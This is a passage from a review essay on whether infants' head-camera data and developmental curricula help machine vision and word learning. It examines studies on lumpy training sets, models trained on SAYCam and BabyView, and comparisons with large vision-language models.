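The teacher chooses the example that makes this number as negative as possible. The term η²‖g‖² is larger for difficult examples, while ⟨w − w\*, g⟩ measures how well the example moves the learner toward the correct parameters. Gradients tend to be large at the start, so the teacher begins with easy examples and introduces harder ones later. Under certain conditions, this order is never slower than a random one and can be exponentially faster.

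The theory supports adapting data to the learner's state more than it supports a fixed order based on age. It also assumes a teacher who already knows the answer, and babies have no such teacher. The learner it describes is much simpler than a deep network.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea that Smith and Slone did not propose: imitating the limits of a newborn's eyesight instead of the things a newborn sees. Their networks began with blurred, nearly gray images, which became sharp and colorful over the first 30 percent of training. Throughout training, the networks also learned to give neighboring video frames similar representations. They report that networks trained this way recognized objects and judged depth better than networks given standard self-supervised training, both with videos of single objects and with head-camera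 recordings from a child.

This agrees with the finding that simple images help at the start. But Cai and colleagues chose the 30 percent by searching for the value that gave the best results, so their schedule is based as much on engineering as on infant development.

### One favorite cup

Smith and Slone's argument about skew was mainly about categories. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), including Smith, looked at skew among the individual objects, or instances, within a category. They identified every instance of eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs, in the 87 mealtimes that Clerkin and Smith had already studied, from infants aged 7 to 11 months. For a given infant, the most common instance made up 48 percent of a category's appearances on average, and the three most common made up 78 percent.

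Images of the same cup were often very similar but sometimes very different, for example when the cup was upside down or partly hidden. When the researchers linked the most similar pairs of images in a category, they found dense clusters with sparser connections between them, a structure they call "lumpy".

They then built small artificial training sets to see whether lumpiness helps. One experiment used computer models of objects in six categories, including cars, chairs and bottles. Each category had six instances for training and two more that the networks saw only in the test. In a category with 600 training images, for example, each of the six instances in the uniform set supplies about 100, all from different angles. In the lumpy set, one instance supplies 35 percent, or 210, and the other five supply 78 each if they share the rest evenly.

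A second experiment used photographs of animals' faces. The uniform set had one photograph each of 250 dogs, 250 cats and so on. The lumpy set had more photographs of one animal and therefore fewer different animals, about 190 per category on average.

Ramirez and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch, with labels, and tested them on new instances of the same categories. Every network did better with the lumpy sets in both experiments. The estimated advantage was 3.83, apparently in percentage points of accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.8. The gain is small, but it goes against the usual expectation that a network generalizes better from a more even spread of instances. The skew was also fairly mild, because the researchers took the 35 percent from the infant who contributed the most data, and the average across infants was higher.

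In both experiments, though, every category had about the same number of images, so the researchers did not test Smith and Slone's suggestion that constantly seeing cups helps a learner recognize something it rarely sees, such as a ladle.

It is also unclear which part of lumpiness helps. The favored instance appears both more often and in more varied views, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two. Training on the same few pictures of one car, repeated to make up 210 images, would help separate them. The researchers also leave open how lumpiness relates to augmentation, the common practice of training on cropped, rotated or recolored copies of each image. Augmentation already gives a network many versions of the same thing, so it might provide some of the same benefit.

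### The step to one-shot learning

None of these experiments measured the shift from slow to one-shot learning that Smith and Slone set out to explain. Ramirez and colleagues came closest on generalization because they tested the networks on new instances, but the networks had already trained on hundreds of labeled images from each category. Tsutsui and colleagues sometimes gave their classifier only one image per toy, but it relied on features from ImageNet and only had to recognize the same toy again. Sheybani and colleagues tested mainly for actions and movements.

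The shape bias has also received little attention. Cai and colleagues included images in which an object's shape suggests one category and its texture another, and report that their method beat standard training across their benchmarks. But they varied blur, color and continuity, not the skew or changing content of infants' views.

One suitable test, Indiana University's ModelVsBaby, compares toddlers with models on silhouettes, blurred pictures and objects reduced to simple solid parts, much like the gray blocks that Yee and colleagues used with children. To test Smith and Slone's account directly, researchers could train a network on infant-like data and teach it names one category at a time. After every few categories, they would show it a single new object with a new name and check whether it extended the name to other objects of the same shape. If a copy of the network trained on an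 equally large static dataset needed many more categories before it began to do this, or never did, that would be good evidence that the structure of infants' data matters.

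## How researchers took the idea up, and the challenge from large datasets

Smith and her collaborators ran many of the experiments that follow up on the essay's proposals. Other groups have also trained models on children's recordings, but mostly to find out how much a model can learn from them, without testing whether the data's structure helps. Models trained on very large collections of images and text have since gained abilities that Smith and Slone thought machines lacked.

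### What later papers cite the essay for

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, cite the essay three times: as a source on how a child's visual experience differs from standard datasets, as an example of work that stresses the special properties of children's data, and as a call for machine learning and developmental psychology to collaborate. They wanted to know whether a learner needs built-in knowledge about objects. That question is much older than the essay, and their experiment doesn't depend on Smith and Slone's argument.

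Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, cite Smith and Slone when they name learning from skewed distributions as a challenge for future work. They suggest that repeated objects and routines are hard for current models but seem to help children, who might learn about a rare item such as a pomegranate more easily at a familiar mealtime. They did not test learning from skewed distributions themselves.

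Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, work on a closely related problem but do not cite the essay in their main text. They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a program might simulate a child's mind and then be educated. Because this idea is much older than Smith and Slone's essay, a project that uses infants' data may not have drawn on the essay.

### How Smith developed the argument

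Smith and Slone said little about how a skewed distribution might help a learner. Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues (2018), in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, offered three hypotheses. The first, "consistency", is that infants ignore rare things and so learn from a small, stable set, which changes as they grow. Cheerios are common at nine months, for example, but grapes come later because babies can choke on them. The second, "bootstrapping", is that familiar things help infants learn about unfamiliar ones. A child who knows what a cup looks like can more easily separate it from a strange object in front of it. The third, "desirable difficulties", is that rare things improve what infants learn about common ones. If all of a child's cups are green, she might identify cups by color, unless she also sees green things that aren't cups.

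Experiments with networks could distinguish between these hypotheses. If consistency is right, removing rare objects from a training set shouldn't affect how well a network recognizes common ones. If desirable difficulties matter, removing the rare objects should make the network worse at recognizing common ones. If bootstrapping is right, removing the common objects should make the rare ones harder to learn. Ramirez and colleagues did not test these predictions, because their categories were all about equally common.

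Smith and colleagues were also more cautious about developmental order than the essay had been. They listed as open questions whether the order matters at all and whether seeing faces early supports object perception. But the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?* reports that in her 2018 award address, Smith was confident that machines might become one-shot category learners if researchers simply fed them infants' head-camera images.

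By 2022 Smith was putting more weight on the learner's own behavior. In *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) summarize her talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. Someone there asked what would happen if AI systems received infants' data instead of random examples. Smith replied that researchers had tried this and that it improved learning, but she distinguished it from having a general learning system that uses its own behavior to produce useful data in each new situation. On this view, recordings leave out part of what makes infants good learners.

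Another participant asked whether researchers could separate the contributions of factors such as handling objects and aligning the head and eyes. Smith thought this would be difficult and doubted its value, because the factors depend so heavily on one another. She may be right about infants, but her answer fits poorly with the essay's call for controlled experiments on networks. Researchers learned a good deal from the toy-play experiments by separating the size of a toy in view from who was holding it.

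AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) reports that Smith gave machine-learning researchers three principles of human learning: the learner controls the input, the curriculum is constrained, and experience comes in episodes of connected events. The first two were already in the essay. The third adds an account of how children learn names they rarely hear. A family may rarely mention pizza but say the word several times during a meal when it is on the table. Smith proposed that such bursts, separated by long gaps, create lasting memories.

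In the talk, she also gave simple, high-contrast edges a role in the first stage of the curriculum, where the essay had emphasized faces. Her team's recordings in Bloomington, Indiana, and Chennai, India, suggested that young babies favor windows, countertops and ceiling fans. She said that a network learns adult-level tasks faster if it is first trained on such simple images. Her claim agrees with the developmental-order experiment by Sheybani and colleagues. A curriculum of simple images is also easier to apply than one of faces, because engineers can select simple images from any collection.

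Her 2025 paper with Ramirez and colleagues again draws implications for machines, but from a narrower claim, about the benefit of lumpy training sets.

### Models trained on children's recordings

SAYCam is a collection of head-camera video from three children, called S, A and Y, who wore the camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Orhan and Lake used 472 hours of it, about 40 days of waking life, to train vision transformers with self-supervised learning. These networks have fewer built-in assumptions about images than CNNs do. Orhan and Lake then tested the networks' features on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognizing places and outlining objects.

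Networks trained on a single child's recordings performed, on average, 65 to 70 percent as well as the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19 percent for an untrained network. These are good results for a few weeks' worth of unlabeled video, and they were similar for all three children.

These results do not show that a child's view is especially good training data. A random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, gave the same average as child S's recordings, which supplied about 3.5 million frames. Neighboring frames are often nearly identical, so the frame count exaggerates how much more data the recordings provided. Training on 200 hours of adults' head-camera video gave 65.6 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for the 194 hours from child S. Short YouTube clips gave 74.5 percent. The standard errors are about seven points, so these differences are hard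 to interpret.

Orhan and Lake allow that children's data may still have special benefits that their broad tests missed, and note that their datasets differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. Smith and Slone also considered it important that consecutive frames often show the same object from slightly different angles. Orhan and Lake's training method made no direct use of this, because it compared altered copies of a single frame.

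Long and colleagues expected better recordings to help. SAYCam's video is blurry and often misses the child's hands, so they used a sharper camera with a taller view. The result was BabyView, the 868-hour dataset in which Yang and colleagues counted objects. But a network trained on 430 hours of it correctly classified 52.2 percent of ImageNet photographs, almost the same as one trained on SAYCam (52.5 percent). A network trained on SAYCam and all of BabyView reached only 53.3 percent.

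A network trained on ImageNet scored 77.6 percent on the ImageNet test. It had an advantage because its training photographs resembled the test images, but it was also better at judging depth and outlining objects. A network trained on adults' head-camera video scored 54.4 percent on the same test, so the difficulty isn't specific to children's views.

Long and colleagues estimate from the trend that their method would need more than ten million hours of such video to match people on ImageNet. At 12 waking hours a day, that is over 2,000 years. The estimate extrapolates thousands of times beyond their data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that more of the same video would improve this method only slowly. They also point out that toddlers can't name all the ImageNet categories, so ImageNet is a poor test of whether a model learns like a toddler.

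### Learning words from what is in view

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network called CVCL on 61 hours of child S's video and the accompanying speech. Its loss was like SimCLR's, except that each frame was paired with something a person said at that moment instead of with another frame. Vong and Lake (2025) report in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* that CVCL matched words to images well in 22 categories from the child's own recordings and modestly in 64 categories from outside them.

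Vong and Lake then tested whether this result depended on one child's recordings. They automatically transcribed about 500 hours of recordings from all three SAYCam children, which gave 266,000 utterances, and trained separate networks on each child's data. In each test, a network had to choose which of four images matched a word. Networks learned from every child's recordings, and differences between the children's data affected the results more than the design of the network did.

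The speech these networks learn from often doesn't describe what the child can see. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how well the two match in 325 hours of speech from 19 children in the BabyView project. They scored the match with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web to give matching pairs similar representations. An utterance such as "There's your green chair" scores highly when the chair is in view, but a remark about the cows the child will see in Ohio doesn't.

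On average, speech was highly aligned with what was in view only about 13 percent of the time, with some families nearer 8 percent and others nearer 16. The measure is rough because CLIP sometimes gave high scores when the named object was missing, as when someone in a kitchen offered to get a fork, and low scores to some pairs that people could match. Still, children evidently learn words even though clear examples are uncommon.

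To study how this mismatch affects models, Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of vision-language model on each of four datasets of roughly similar size. CLIP+ learns to match images with text, and LLaVA learns to write captions. Each test question had two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. The questions covered nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from the model's own training data, including rare ones.

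They also measured how well the language in each dataset matched the images by comparing CLIP's similarity scores for the real pairs with its scores for randomly shuffled ones. A result of 0 means the real pairs match no better than random ones, and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap.

| Training data | Match between language and images | CLIP+ accuracy (%) | LLaVA accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
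| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.02 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The models trained on BabyView did little better than guessing. This is compatible with Vong and Lake's finding that their networks learned something about words in a familiar setting. Vong and Lake tested common categories, mostly with images from the same children's recordings used in training, while Lin and colleagues tested whether knowledge extended to rarer words and new kinds of image.

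Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak alignment. As they gave more of the photographs the wrong captions, accuracy fell, reaching chance when every caption was shuffled. But CLIP+ still scored 61.2 percent with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, well above its score on BabyView. Either BabyView's speech matches its images less often than those captions matched the photographs, or something else about the video, such as clutter, also lowers the model's accuracy.

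These studies show that models can learn from a child's data, which matters for the debate about built-in knowledge. But none of them compared a child's recordings with a copy in which only the order or the skew had changed, so they don't show that the data's structure is an advantage. When they compared children's video with curated images, the curated images usually gave better results.

Smith and Slone recommended infants' data as a way to improve machines, whereas Lin and colleagues use them as a difficult test of algorithms. Entrants to their public challenge may train only on BabyView, so they can improve the method but not the data. Their approach is compatible with the essay's view that toddlers have algorithms suited to their experience, but it counts against Smith's more hopeful remark in 2018 that the images alone might be enough.

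### Large models and the two-year-old

Smith and Slone wrote that machine vision needed many examples for each new category and could not learn to learn. Neither claim describes today's large models. CLIP can sort images into categories using only the categories' names, without further training on them. Lin and colleagues also mention Flamingo, a 2022 model that can learn in context, which means it uses a few examples supplied with a question without any change to its weights. This is a form of learning to learn, since earlier training lets the model handle new tasks faster. Researchers call this ability few-shot learning, and Long and colleagues list it among the signature achievements of AI.

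In the test by Lin and colleagues, existing large models scored between 79 and 93 percent overall. One of them, PE-Core-B, got 98.7 percent of the questions about nouns and adjectives right. These models learned from large collections of images and text, without handling objects or following a developmental order. Engineers can therefore build models that recognize ordinary objects without copying how infants learn.

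This doesn't establish that the models match a two-year-old at the dax task. A model trained on web captions probably had thousands of tractors in its training data, so recognizing one without further training isn't the same as learning a category from a single instance. A fairer comparison would use an object and a name that could not have been in that data.

Defenders of the essay can reply that large models need far more data than children do. This is clearly true of language. Long and colleagues contrast the hundreds of billions of words behind few-shot learning with the tens of millions that children hear. It is less clear for images. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day would take in about 158 million frames by her second birthday, at the five frames per second that Orhan and Lake used. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs. Smith and Slone themselves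 insisted that a child's data are massive. Those data have little variety and few labels, so her success still needs explaining, but this doesn't show that the structure of her experience explains it.

Lin and colleagues point out that good curated data is limited, and that smart glasses and robots produce video much more like an infant's than like a photo collection. They cite a test in which vision-language models correctly answered only 24 to 52 percent of questions about video from wearable devices. Engineers therefore have a reason to study learning from such video, even if large collections work well elsewhere.

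A second reply is that machines may recognize objects without using shape as people do. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested this with images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an elephant with a butterfly's texture. Some images were flat silhouettes, and others kept the shading that shows an object's three-dimensional form. People identified the shapes much better than any of the networks did, but the gap was smaller when the images had shading.

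Shading helped people most when they saw an object from an unusual angle, but it helped the networks most with ordinary views. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern, like texture. If so, a network could choose the right object in the dax task without understanding shape in the way Smith and Slone think toddlers do.

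This evidence has two limits as a defense of the essay. The experimenters told people to identify the shape and ignore the texture, but an image classifier can't follow instructions. A low shape score may therefore partly reflect what the network tends to use rather than what it can recognize. Cutler and colleagues also didn't test the large multimodal models that pose the main challenge, so their results can't show how those models use shape.

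The networks they tested do support the essay's more general point that training data affect what a learner pays attention to. Earlier researchers had made one network rely more on shape by adding photographs redrawn in painterly styles to its training data, and another by blurring some of its training images to imitate babies' vision and peripheral vision. The redrawn photographs resemble nothing in an infant's life, so a training set modeled on infants' experience is only one way to encourage attention to shape.

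Smith and Slone promised new principles of learning, not victories in competitions, so the success of large models doesn't refute them. But their promise is hard to test, because almost any result could count as a principle. The clearest candidates so far come from the controlled experiments on simple early scenes and on many views of one instance.

The first principle Smith gave in 2023, that the learner controls the input, has had no comparable test, because these networks all learned from existing recordings. Testing it would require comparing a robot or simulated learner that chooses what to look at next with a second learner that receives the same images without choosing them.
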